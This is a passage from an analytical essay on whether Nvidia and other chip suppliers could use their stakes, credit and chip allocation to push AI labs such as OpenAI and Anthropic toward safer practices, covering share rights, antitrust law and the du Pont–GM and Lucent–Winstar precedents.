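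The Information called Nvidia "something of a central bank" for such buyers. Many central banks also supervise the banks they lend to. Nvidia could similarly require cloud companies to check the safety practices of the labs they serve as a condition of its support. This would affect only labs that need those cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic can also rent from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which don't need Nvidia's credit.

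### How a very large buyer gains power

A supplier can quickly find another buyer for a small order, but not for a large share of its output. Nvidia says some end users of its products each account for 10% or more of its revenue. In the quarter to July, 10% was $9.6 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expects AI labs' share of the company's business to grow.

Large buyers also affect how much Nvidia orders from its own suppliers. Its commitments for parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and have kept rising since. Of the July total, $267 billion is due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of it, but it made these commitments based on forecasts from a small group of customers. If one of them cuts its forecast, Nvidia may have to find another use for billions of dollars of memory.

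The biggest buyers can also afford to design their own chips. Suppose a design costs $3 billion and saves the buyer 30% on each chip. A company that spends $2 billion a year on chips saves $0.6 billion a year and needs five years to recover the cost, by which time the design is obsolete. A company that spends $40 billion a year saves $12 billion and recovers the cost in three months. Nvidia's high margin makes this more tempting, because a buyer that designs its own chips avoids paying it.

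Nvidia gives some buyers long payment terms even though chips are in short supply, which suggests that strong customers can already bargain. In July, one direct customer owed Nvidia about $13.9 billion, or 22% of all the money owed to the company. That customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for several end users, rather than a lab or a cloud company. Even so, a supplier has reason to avoid a dispute with a customer that owes it so much.

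The labs that most need watching also need the most chips, which gives Nvidia leverage over them, but they are the customers it would find hardest to replace once the shortage ends. Nvidia therefore has its best chance to ask for a safety condition while chips are scarce and the labs' own chip designs are still at an early stage.

### Nvidia's claim that investment does not affect who gets chips

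After the 2025 letter with OpenAI, an Nvidia spokesperson denied to Godoy that the company uses its chips to favour the companies it invests in. In February 2024, Huang told analysts that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready.

If that description is accurate, Nvidia isn't using its leverage, because neither pleasing Nvidia nor taking risks with safety changes a lab's place in the queue. Other labs would welcome the policy, since it protects them from a supplier that owns part of their competitor. But Huang's promise to cut off an unsafe customer would be an exception to this policy, and he hasn't explained who would decide when to make one or on what evidence.

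Even if the denial is true and nobody in Nvidia's sales department gives an investee special treatment, the company's financial support can still affect who gets chips. If chips go first to customers with finished data centres, a customer that gets help with land, power and buildings will move up the queue. Nvidia's guarantees give that kind of help to customers it selects.

If the denial is false, Nvidia already favours some customers for commercial reasons. It would then have the means to restrict a lab on safety grounds, but a lab it refused would have good reason to suspect favouritism.

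Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether it favours the companies it finances. Between the April and July quarters, its sales to large cloud companies rose by 13%, while sales to AI cloud companies, industry and other enterprises rose by 25%. Favouritism could explain the faster growth in the second group, but so could the financing itself, by allowing companies to order more. Nvidia credits strong demand from AI start-ups, businesses and governments. A better test would compare delivery dates for customers that ordered at the same time and had data centres equally ready, but Nvidia does not publish those dates.

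Competition authorities may be able to get the terms of these deals. Nvidia says that regulators in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have asked about its allocation of supply and its investments in companies that develop AI models. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but if Nvidia refused to supply a lab on safety grounds, it might have to justify the decision to the same officials who are asking whether it favours the labs it partly owns.

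## Votes, board seats and the laws that discourage using them

An investor that can't get a safety condition into a contract might try to use its shares instead. Directors and managers, not shareholders, decide how long a lab tests a model and when to release it, so an investor's influence depends on its rights to choose those people, learn what they are doing or block their decisions.

| Right | What it allows | Safety decision it could reach |
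|---|---|---|
| Vote | Electing directors; approving mergers and changes to the charter | Who oversees the lab, and whether it keeps its public mission |
| Board seat | Voting on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive | Delaying a release, paying for more testing or replacing a reckless chief executive |
| Observer seat | Attending board meetings and speaking, without a vote | Raising a concern before the board decides |
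| Information right | Receiving accounts and other agreed reports | Learning of a serious incident, if the agreement covers incidents |
| Consent right | Blocking actions listed in an agreement, such as a merger | Stopping the lab from abolishing a safety committee, if that is on the list |
| Freedom to sell | Leaving, or threatening to leave | Making it harder for the lab to raise money |

A board seat is the most direct of these, but one director among seven can lose every vote. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, directors also owe their duties to the company whose board they sit on. An Nvidia executive on a lab's board would have to put the lab's interests ahead of Nvidia's.

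A consent right covers fewer decisions, but its holder can block them without allies. Investors normally ask for one to protect their money, for example against a merger at a low price, and a veto over releasing an untested model would be unusual. Selling shares gives a supplier little leverage. It works only if the lab's managers care about the share price. The supplier also takes a loss on the shares it hasn't yet sold, and afterwards it has none left to bargain with.

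### What the suppliers' shares allow them to do

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish how it divides power. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares with the same claim on profits. Anthropic offered public investors Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, and their holders are mainly what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners".

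Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but both hold Class N shares and can't vote for directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Court filings in 2025 had already described Google as having no votes, board seat or observer seat at Anthropic, and the prospectus confirms that Google has no votes.

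Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google, also bought $26 billion of new Class N shares alongside the public offering. At the offer price of $83, they bought about 313 million shares, less than 2% of the company. Even if these shares had carried votes, they would have given the buyers little power.

Outside investors had slightly more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops, concludes from the company's charter that holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. Under the new charter, that separate seat apparently no longer exists, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote.

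The suppliers' contracts give them more leverage than their shares do. Zinner points out that these contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but finds no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip company Broadcom can charge 13% interest instead of 9% on notes issued during a "Breach Period", and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. A supplier can use rights like these to pressure a lab over money or growth, but they give it no obvious way to object to a badly tested model.

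Nvidia's voting rights in OpenAI are harder to establish. A person close to OpenAI said in September 2025 that Nvidia would get non-voting shares under the $100 billion plan, RTÉ reported, but the two companies later replaced that plan. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) doesn't mention votes in its coverage of the $30 billion purchase that followed. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), so its share terms are not yet public. The new shares probably have no votes either, since OpenAI had little reason to offer better terms for less money. Even with votes, Nvidia's stake of about 3.5% would be too small to outvote the other shareholders.

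Elon Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, according to listing documents reported by investingLive (2026). Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten, and Musk owns nearly all of Class B. Doan's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) reports the value of Nvidia's holding, but all shareholders other than Musk have less than 15% of the votes combined. If Nvidia thought Musk was running the AI business dangerously, it could complain to him or sell its shares.

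Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave carry votes, though CoreWeave's founders hold shares with ten votes each. Nvidia's rights to buy shares in Nebius and IREN carry no votes until it exercises them.

### What the competition authorities found

Votes are only part of an investor's influence. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. They used legal powers to obtain the companies' documents and found that the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, some control over certain decisions and some exclusivity. The partnerships could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get.

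The FTC staff were concerned about competition, because a lab tied to one cloud company might find it hard to switch and other developers might struggle to get computing. The information could be useful for safety, since an investor that sees how a lab trains its models is more likely to notice problems than one that sees only quarterly accounts. But this is of limited use if the investor has no right to act on what it learns.

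The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether any counted as a merger. The lowest level of influence that can count is "material influence", meaning that one company can affect another's policy without controlling it. This influence can come from contracts and financial dependence as well as from shares.

The CMA dropped the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds, so it never had to decide how much influence Amazon had. Two months later it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

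Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Microsoft and Nvidia "passive investors", according to MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI signals a major transformation* (2025), but the CMA's finding makes that hard to accept for Microsoft. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied most of the money and computing while OpenAI grew. A chipmaker is likely to gain influence in the same way, because the lab depends on it. That makes the Ohio guarantee a better source of influence for Nvidia than its OpenAI shares.

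The CMA's test also makes it harder for suppliers to take responsibility for safety. A veto over a lab's releases would bring a supplier closer to material influence and could lead to a merger investigation, so its lawyers would probably advise it to ask for weaker rights.

### The trust and the foundation

Anthropic's structure would keep most outside investors from deciding board elections even if they had votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors through a special share. The seven co-founders jointly own another special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and so decides the other three seats. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%.

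The founders' share was meant to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders, and it disappears if the group has fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Suppliers would gain nothing if the founders lost control of their majority in either way, because Class N doesn't vote with Class A.

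The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. The four in office at the listing included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so they can't order a delay themselves and would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

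In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is a strong safety check. Mowshowitz describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule it if the employees support them. If that reading is right, the trust protects Anthropic from its investors more reliably than from its founders.

OpenAI gives most of the equivalent power to one body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Since the October 2025 reorganisation, the foundation has appointed the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, the foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to fix a problem or hold back a model. Microsoft's stake after the reorganisation was slightly larger than the foundation's, at about 27% to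 26%, but came with no comparable power. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they may not be very independent of the managers they oversee.

Both structures would thwart a supplier that wanted a lab to train faster and buy more chips, as well as one that had honestly concluded the lab was reckless. Pressure to train faster is more likely, because a chip supplier earns more from larger training runs, so the protection probably does more good than harm. It would do harm if the trustees or the foundation came to overlook the same problems as the managers, because no outside owner could then replace them.

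Even without owning shares, a worried supplier could still write to Anthropic's trustees, who can change a majority of the board.

Shareholders without votes still have one formal right, which is to sue the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders who own 2% of such a company can sue if directors fail to do this. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. The statute doesn't require voting shares, so Nvidia almost certainly qualifies at Anthropic.

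Nvidia would probably lose a suit claiming that a lab was neglecting its mission. Delaware courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless nobody of sound judgment would approve the decision. Still, a lab would not want to answer that claim from its chip supplier in court.

### Rules that favour passive investors

A supplier could ask for voting shares and a board seat in its next deal. US law allows this but places fewer burdens on an investor that stays passive.

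The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act normally requires a company that buys voting shares worth more than about $134 million in 2026 to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait 30 days. The Act exempts a buyer that ends up with no more than 10% of the votes and buys solely for investment. Under the FTC's rules, such a buyer must have no intention of taking part in the basic business decisions of the company it invests in. Buying non-voting shares requires no notice.

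ValueAct, an activist investment fund, relied on this exemption when it bought shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil-services companies that planned to merge. The Justice Department sued, arguing that ValueAct had intended to influence the merger, and in 2016 the fund paid $11 million to settle. A supplier that bought 3% of a lab's voting shares to press for slower releases could face the same charge, because the timing of a release is a basic business decision.

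This is only a nuisance, because the supplier can give notice, pay a fee of at most a few million dollars and wait. Nvidia knows the procedure, since its purchase of about 4% of Intel went through US antitrust clearance in December 2025.

Disclosure rules also discourage investors from using their votes. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to report its holding to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A passive investor can use a short form, but one that wants to influence the company has to file a longer form within five business days, explain its plans and update the explanation when they change. Non-voting shares don't count towards the 5%, so these rules don't apply to Amazon's and Google's Class N holdings.

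In February 2025 the SEC's staff widened their view of what counts as influence over a company. An investor that tells managers it will vote against directors unless the company adopts its recommendation may now have to file Schedule 13D, the longer disclosure form. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest fund managers, briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say. A supplier with voting shares in an AI cloud company would face the same question if it linked its votes to how the company checks its customers. It could still do so, but it would have to disclose this publicly.

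Section 8 of the Clayton Act, one of the main US antitrust laws, bans the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The Justice Department also applies the ban to an investor that puts different people on the two boards. If Nvidia had one representative on OpenAI's board and another on Anthropic's, it would probably break the law, because the two labs compete in almost everything they sell.

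A board seat at only one lab might be lawful for Nvidia. It develops AI models and so competes with the labs to some extent, but Section 8 has an exception where the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total. The test uses sales from the last completed financial year, so Nvidia's threshold is about $4.3 billion, more than it is likely to earn from models. The ban therefore mainly affects investors that want to oversee several labs at once, as an industry-wide safety effort would require.

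Observer seats may not offer a way around Section 8. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told a court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies shouldn't be able to escape the law by appointing observers. Microsoft had given up its observer seat at OpenAI six months earlier, while regulators were looking into the partnership.

### When a refusal to sell looks like exclusion

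The broadest rule is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. It sets no minimum stake. The Supreme Court applied it to du Pont's 23% of General Motors in 1957, and regulators can question an investor that owns far less. The law exempts shares bought solely for investment if the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department describe three ways a partial stake can cause harm: the investor may influence how the company competes, have less reason to compete against it, or learn its commercial secrets. Non-voting shares address only part of the first concern, and a supplier could still favour a company it partly owns.

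Suppose Nvidia decides that a lab that competes with OpenAI, and in which Nvidia owns no shares, is training models recklessly, and stops selling it chips. The lab's next model comes out six months late. Some of its customers move to OpenAI, whose shares rise, and Nvidia sells the chips to other buyers. An antitrust investigator would see a dominant supplier that profited from cutting off a rival of a company it partly owns. Allensworth, the law professor who criticised Nvidia's OpenAI investment, had warned of this incentive.

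Nvidia would have a reasonable defence. The Supreme Court held in *Colgate* (1919) that American companies can generally choose their customers unless they are trying to create or maintain a monopoly. One of the rare exceptions is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had ended a joint ticket with the fourth and wouldn't sell it lift tickets even at full price. The owner had turned away revenue to hurt a competitor and had no convincing business reason for doing so.

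A lab is Nvidia's customer rather than its direct competitor, which makes the case weaker than *Aspen*. The chip shortage weakens it further, because Nvidia loses little revenue by refusing one lab when another buyer takes the chips. But this also means Nvidia can favour some labs over others at little cost. An investigator who couldn't win a case over the refusal might instead ask a court to make Nvidia sell its shareholding.

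Safety alone is a risky antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. That case involved an agreement among competitors, and a supplier acting alone has much more freedom. Even so, Nvidia would be safer arguing that a particular lab had failed a particular test than that the labs were racing too fast.

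Nvidia would therefore lose money on its shares if it restricted OpenAI, and would invite an antitrust complaint if it restricted a lab in which it owns nothing. Google would be the most awkward target, since it competes with OpenAI in models and with Nvidia in chips.

Nvidia would also be acting while under investigation. Hess reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) that the Justice Department is reviewing the purchase and has spent years investigating Nvidia's wider business practices. The review reportedly covers concerns about pressure on customers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Stanciuc reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) that officials are also examining whether Nvidia structured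 a licensing deal with Groq, a smaller chip designer whose founder it hired, to avoid an antitrust review.

None of these inquiries is known to focus on Nvidia's stakes in labs, although regulators in several countries have asked about its investments in model developers. In November 2026, the news site Semafor found no sign that the Justice Department planned criminal charges against Nvidia, according to *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. But a company accused of pressuring its customers has an obvious reason not to impose new conditions on them, even for a good cause.

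### A written standard

A supplier can reduce the legal risk by writing down a standard before it needs to apply one. Nvidia might announce, for instance, that every customer planning a training run above a certain size must pass an assessment by an outside body. A customer that failed would have 90 days to fix the problem before Nvidia slowed its deliveries. The people deciding whether to slow deliveries would have no responsibility for Nvidia's investments and would record their reasons.

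Such a policy would make it much harder to argue that Nvidia had invented a safety concern to help OpenAI. The policy would be even more convincing if Nvidia also delayed OpenAI's chips after OpenAI failed the assessment. An audit requirement also gives competition lawyers less to object to than some terms Nvidia already uses. The Ohio agreement keeps other chipmakers' equipment out of a very large site for 20 years, whereas a safety audit needn't affect where a lab buys its chips.

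Nvidia could also use the Justice Department's business review procedure, which lets a company describe a planned policy and learn whether officials currently intend to challenge it. Nvidia might hesitate to volunteer more documents during an investigation, but a favourable answer would help it considerably when the first restricted lab complained.

A rule that applies equally to every lab can still burden some more than others. If an assessment costs $20 million, it will be a minor expense for OpenAI but will take a tenth of the money of a new lab with $200 million in funding. Nvidia would also have to choose the assessor and the pass mark, and a lab that failed would examine whether either choice favored the labs that Nvidia partly owns.

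The written standard protects a supplier only if the supplier acts alone. A lab that Nvidia refused would turn to AMD, Google or Amazon, so the refusal would work much better if all four companies adopted the same rule. But if they agreed to refuse the same customer, they could face a claim that they had organised a boycott, which courts treat far more severely than one company's choice of customers. They could safely enforce the standard together only if a government required it or Congress exempted it from antitrust law.

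## Two earlier cases: du Pont and General Motors, Lucent and Winstar

Suppliers had financial stakes in their customers long before AI labs existed, and American courts have described in detail how two of them used the power this gave them. The chemical company du Pont owned about a quarter of General Motors (GM), which bought paint and artificial leather from it. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent more than a billion dollars to Winstar, a phone company that agreed to buy most of its equipment from Lucent.

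Neither dispute was about safety, and both are extreme examples, because a supplier that leaves its customer alone rarely ends up in court. The cases can't show how often suppliers that invest in their customers interfere with them, but they do show how a supplier can get its way with a customer, and what du Pont and Lucent wanted when they had that influence.

### Du Pont takes charge at General Motors

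Du Pont made a fortune from explosives in the First World War and set aside $90 million to expand into other products. In December 1917 its treasurer, John Raskob, proposed spending $25 million of this on GM shares. Raskob expected good dividends, but also orders. The stake, he wrote, would "undoubtedly secure for us the entire Fabrikoid, Pyralin, paint and varnish business" of the carmaker, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957). (Fabrikoid was an artificial leather and Pyralin a celluloid sheet used for car windows.)

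By 1920 du Pont had spent about $49 million and owned nearly 24% of GM. The chemical company's president, Pierre du Pont, had chaired GM's board since 1915. Du Pont's nominees held six of GM's 20 board seats and five of the seven on its finance committee, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Company* (1954). GM's founder, William Durant, ran the factories.

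Du Pont had little warning of the crisis that followed, despite all its seats at GM. Durant had been borrowing to prop up GM's share price, and by the autumn of 1920 he owed banks and brokers $27 million, secured on about 2.7 million GM shares. Pierre du Pont and Raskob learned of this in November. If Durant had defaulted, his lenders could have dumped the shares on the market. The finance committee may have had no right to see the debts, because they were Durant's own. Even so, a lab's chief executive could similarly keep a risk from the board.

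Du Pont set up a company that borrowed $20 million, paid off Durant's creditors and took over most of his shares. This raised du Pont's stake to about 38%. Pierre du Pont replaced Durant as GM's president.

He held the job until May 1923 and gave the car divisions more independence, under a plan that the GM executive Alfred Sloan had drawn up in Durant's time. He cut the executive committee from ten members to four, three of them du Pont men, and appointed new managers at four of the five car divisions on Sloan's recommendation. He also promoted a scheme that let about eighty senior managers buy GM shares, mostly out of future bonuses. Du Pont supplied those shares and gradually gave up their votes, which brought its voting stake back to about 23% by 1938.

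Time's *The $2.7 Billion Question* argued that GM would quite likely not have survived without du Pont. That may give du Pont too much credit, since Sloan had designed the most important reform and other investors also put in money in 1920. Du Pont gave Sloan the power to carry out his plan. A supplier that wanted a lab to set up a stronger safety team might likewise find that someone inside had already proposed it and needed an owner's backing.

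Du Pont could give that backing because it had votes and board seats, and because its customer was in trouble. It also had good reason to want GM well run. In 1947 GM bought $26.6 million of goods from du Pont, about 3% of du Pont's sales. In 1955 GM earned more than $1 billion, and du Pont's 23% share of that was over $230 million. Even allowing for growth between those years, du Pont had far more at stake in GM's profits than in its sales to GM.

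One joint venture between du Pont and GM did endanger the public. GM's researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", and in 1922 the companies agreed that du Pont would make it and a GM subsidiary would market it. The District Court described its production as extremely hazardous. Lead poisoning killed workers who made the additive, and leaded petrol damaged people's health for decades before governments phased it out. Du Pont's stake in GM gave it an extra reason to sell the product, because it stood to profit as part-owner of GM as well as manufacturer. Most of the harm fell on people with no shares in either company.

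### Did the shares win du Pont its orders?

Du Pont's executives tried to turn the stake into sales. J. A. Haskell, a former du Pont sales manager who became a GM vice-president, arranged to find out which suppliers each division was using. The Supreme Court thought GM's purchasing staff would have taken this as a hint to buy from du Pont. The head of Flint Varnish, then GM's main paint supplier, expected to lose GM's business and asked Durant to buy the firm. Du Pont bought it instead. By August 1921, four of GM's eight operating divisions were buying all their paint from du Pont, and seven were buying all their celluloid from it.

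Pierre du Pont, who by then chaired both companies, wrote that the change of management at Cadillac, Oakland and Olds should allow du Pont to sell them nearly all the paint and artificial leather they needed. The District Court accepted testimony that he had replaced division managers for reasons unrelated to du Pont's products. He could have had those reasons and also expected more sales. A supplier that helped replace a lab's reckless chief executive might likewise have a sound safety reason and still hope that the successor would buy more chips, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

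The government sued in 1949, arguing that the stake gave du Pont an illegal advantage over other suppliers. Judge Walter La Buy dismissed the case in 1954 after a trial of nearly seven months, but the Supreme Court reversed his decision in 1957 by four votes to two. Du Pont had supplied 68% of GM's paints and other finishes in 1947, and the Court found an "overwhelming" inference that the shareholding had helped du Pont win that business. The government had to show a reasonable probability that the stake would lead to a monopoly in supplying carmakers, but it did not have to prove that anyone had meant to shut out competitors.

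Justice Harold Burton, who dissented along with Felix Frankfurter, thought that du Pont had won the business mostly by having better paint. Finishing a car with varnish took between 12 and 33 days, and the finish lasted less than a year. Du Pont's Duco lacquer dried quickly and lasted longer, and by the end of 1925 it was on every make of car except Ford and GM's Cadillac. Most of the carmakers that chose it did not have du Pont as a shareholder. Two GM divisions, Cadillac and Oldsmobile, moved to a competing lacquer in 1927. GM also bought hardly any of its adhesives from du Pont, which would be odd if du Pont's stake were the reason GM bought its products.

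The majority and Burton also disagreed about a 1926 letter. In it, John Pratt, a GM vice-president who had once worked for du Pont, told the head of GM's Delco-Light division that du Pont deserved the larger share of orders where quality, service and price were equal, because it had rescued GM in 1920. The majority treated the letter as typical of du Pont's policy. Burton pointed out that Delco-Light kept buying from du Pont's competitor, even though du Pont's paint was cheaper.

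Burton's account of how GM's divisions chose their paint is more convincing than the majority's because it covers the whole period, while the majority's evidence of pressure comes mostly from documents written between 1918 and 1926. His account suggests that GM's managers could resist pressure from du Pont's executives, though the executives may still have applied it. The Fisher brothers, who ran GM's car-body business, kept their old suppliers for years after GM had bought the whole business. Managers with that much independence could also refuse a supplier's advice on safety.

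Du Pont's influence seems to have been greatest while GM needed rescuing. La Buy found that du Pont had not controlled GM since the 1920s, although it cast more than half of the votes at some annual meetings. Sloan, who succeeded Pierre du Pont as president, chose the managers, and in 1937 he merged two board committees despite du Pont's misgivings. The Supreme Court's majority believed that the stake had become more powerful over time, because more than 436,000 shareholders owned the rest of GM and most held very few shares. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to give up its GM shares. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* calls this the largest forced divestiture under antitrust law since 1911.

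### Lending to phone companies around 2000

Lucent's power over Winstar came from credit. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, start-up phone companies building networks across the United States had little income, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts Lucent's commitments to its customers at $8.1 billion, Nortel's at $3.1 billion and Cisco's at $2.4 billion. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* gives a lower figure for Lucent, $5.7 billion of commitments in one year.

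Lending of this kind let a maker report sales to customers that could not otherwise have paid, though an accounting rule limited this. RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers* described the rule, which applied to loans to a customer with no other source of income. The maker could not count the sale as revenue until the customer paid or the maker sold the loan. This protected investors from the most doubtful sales, but it also gave Lucent a reason to sell its loans.

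Lucent's sales staff overrode warnings that some customers might never pay, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). The company used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000. Then investors stopped funding the start-ups, and Tunguz counts 47 that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Their assets were worth little to anyone else because so many companies had built similar networks at once. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to one of them, NETtel, and the best offer for its assets after it went bankrupt was $21.4 million.

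Lucent survived as a much smaller company. Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that its annual revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, though it also spun off several businesses during that period.

### What Lucent made Winstar buy

In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on almost everything Winstar owned, and agreed to build a broadband network for it. Winstar promised to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Schubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (2009), Winstar had to pay a surcharge if it missed the quota, but this came to at most $3 million a year. Winstar had more reason to fear that Lucent would refuse its next request for a loan.

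Lucent lacked the skills to build the whole network, so a Winstar subsidiary did much of the work and billed Lucent. Winstar then borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent for the work, and Lucent paid the subsidiary. The money ended up back in the Winstar group, and Winstar owed Lucent more than before. Lucent paid the subsidiary about $325 million in this way between January 1999 and October 2000. Winstar wanted the arrangement because it made Winstar's accounts look better.

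Winstar raised money from banks in May 2000 and repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. To keep a good customer, Lucent immediately opened a second credit line, on which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. Two terms became important later. If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could demand that it refinance the debt. And if Winstar's banks increased their loans, the extra money had to go to Lucent.

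By then Lucent needed Winstar's orders to meet its sales targets. In the last month of each quarter, Winstar's purchases from Lucent were on average eight times as large as in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000 Lucent proposed a $25 million software sale, and within nine days the deal had grown to $135 million. Less than $20 million of the software had any value to Winstar. Lucent agreed to give Winstar credits to cover the cost, and the companies put a later date on the paperwork so that Lucent could report nearly the whole amount as revenue that quarter.

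Winstar was a participant as well as a victim. One of its executives, David Ackerman, told a colleague that Winstar needed little of what Lucent was selling but he could do "creative things" to get near Lucent's number. The SEC (2005) accused Ackerman of signing a document that disguised the timing of a side agreement. Lucent later corrected its accounts and paid a fine.

The purchases pushed Winstar's debt above $500 million, so Lucent could have demanded refinancing immediately. It waited because the demand would have made Winstar's trouble public just as Winstar was about to receive new money from others. In December 2000 the German manufacturer Siemens lent Winstar $200 million, and private investors put in $270 million. Winstar asked to keep at least half of the Siemens loan. Lucent threatened to stop lending unless it got everything, and Winstar wired Lucent $188.2 million on 7 December.

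Three months later Lucent refused to pay a further bill of about $62 million from Winstar's subsidiary. In April 2001 Winstar missed around $75 million in interest payments and filed for bankruptcy. It also sued Lucent for $10 billion, as Gregson (2001) reported in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*.

### How the law penalises a lender that takes control

A failing company may pay the creditor it fears most and leave nothing for the others. American bankruptcy law therefore lets a trustee recover certain payments the company made on old debts while it was insolvent. The trustee can normally go back only 90 days before the bankruptcy, or a year if the payment went to an "insider". The law defines directors and people in control of the company as insiders. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before it went bankrupt, so Lucent could keep the money unless it too counted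 as an insider.

Lucent argued that a lender should count as an insider only if it ran the company day to day. After a trial, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware ruled against it in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (2005). The Third Circuit upheld the main findings and held that a creditor can be an insider without controlling the company, if the two are close and do not deal with each other as independent businesses would. *Important Third Circuit Decision*, by the law firm Davis Polk, summed up the test as an "ability to coerce" the borrower, an ability Lucent had used.

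Lucent had to return the $188.2 million. The courts also moved its remaining claims, roughly $900 million, behind those of every other creditor. Most of those claims were probably already worthless, so the move cost Lucent about $21 million, which it would have received as a secured lender. Lucent also owed another $62 million or so for the bill it had refused to pay.

Nvidia could face the same risk with customers that get long payment terms. Suppose an AI cloud company receives $2 billion of chips, pays for them nine months later and goes bankrupt five months after that. An ordinary supplier would keep the $2 billion. If a court decided that Nvidia was an insider and that the cloud company was already insolvent when it paid, Nvidia might have to give the money back.

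A safety condition alone would not make Nvidia an insider. The Third Circuit contrasted Lucent with a bank that had threatened to shut down a roofing company unless it provided a mortgage as security. An earlier court had not considered that bank to be in control, because it was only trying to secure repayment. Lucent had gone further by making Winstar buy things useful only to Lucent. An audit that both companies agreed to when they signed the loan would look like an ordinary lending term. Nvidia would take a greater risk if it used a struggling customer's need for cash to dictate who runs the company, even for safety reasons. Other creditors could then argue that Nvidia had taken control of the company and should be paid last.

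### How Nvidia's position differs

| | Du Pont and GM, 1921 | Lucent and Winstar, 2000 | Nvidia and OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's hold on the customer | About 38% of the shares | Up to $1 billion of loans at a time | About 3.5% of the shares; lease guarantee of up to $105 billion, not yet in force |
| Who ran the customer | Du Pont's former president | Winstar's own managers | Managers answerable to a non-profit foundation |
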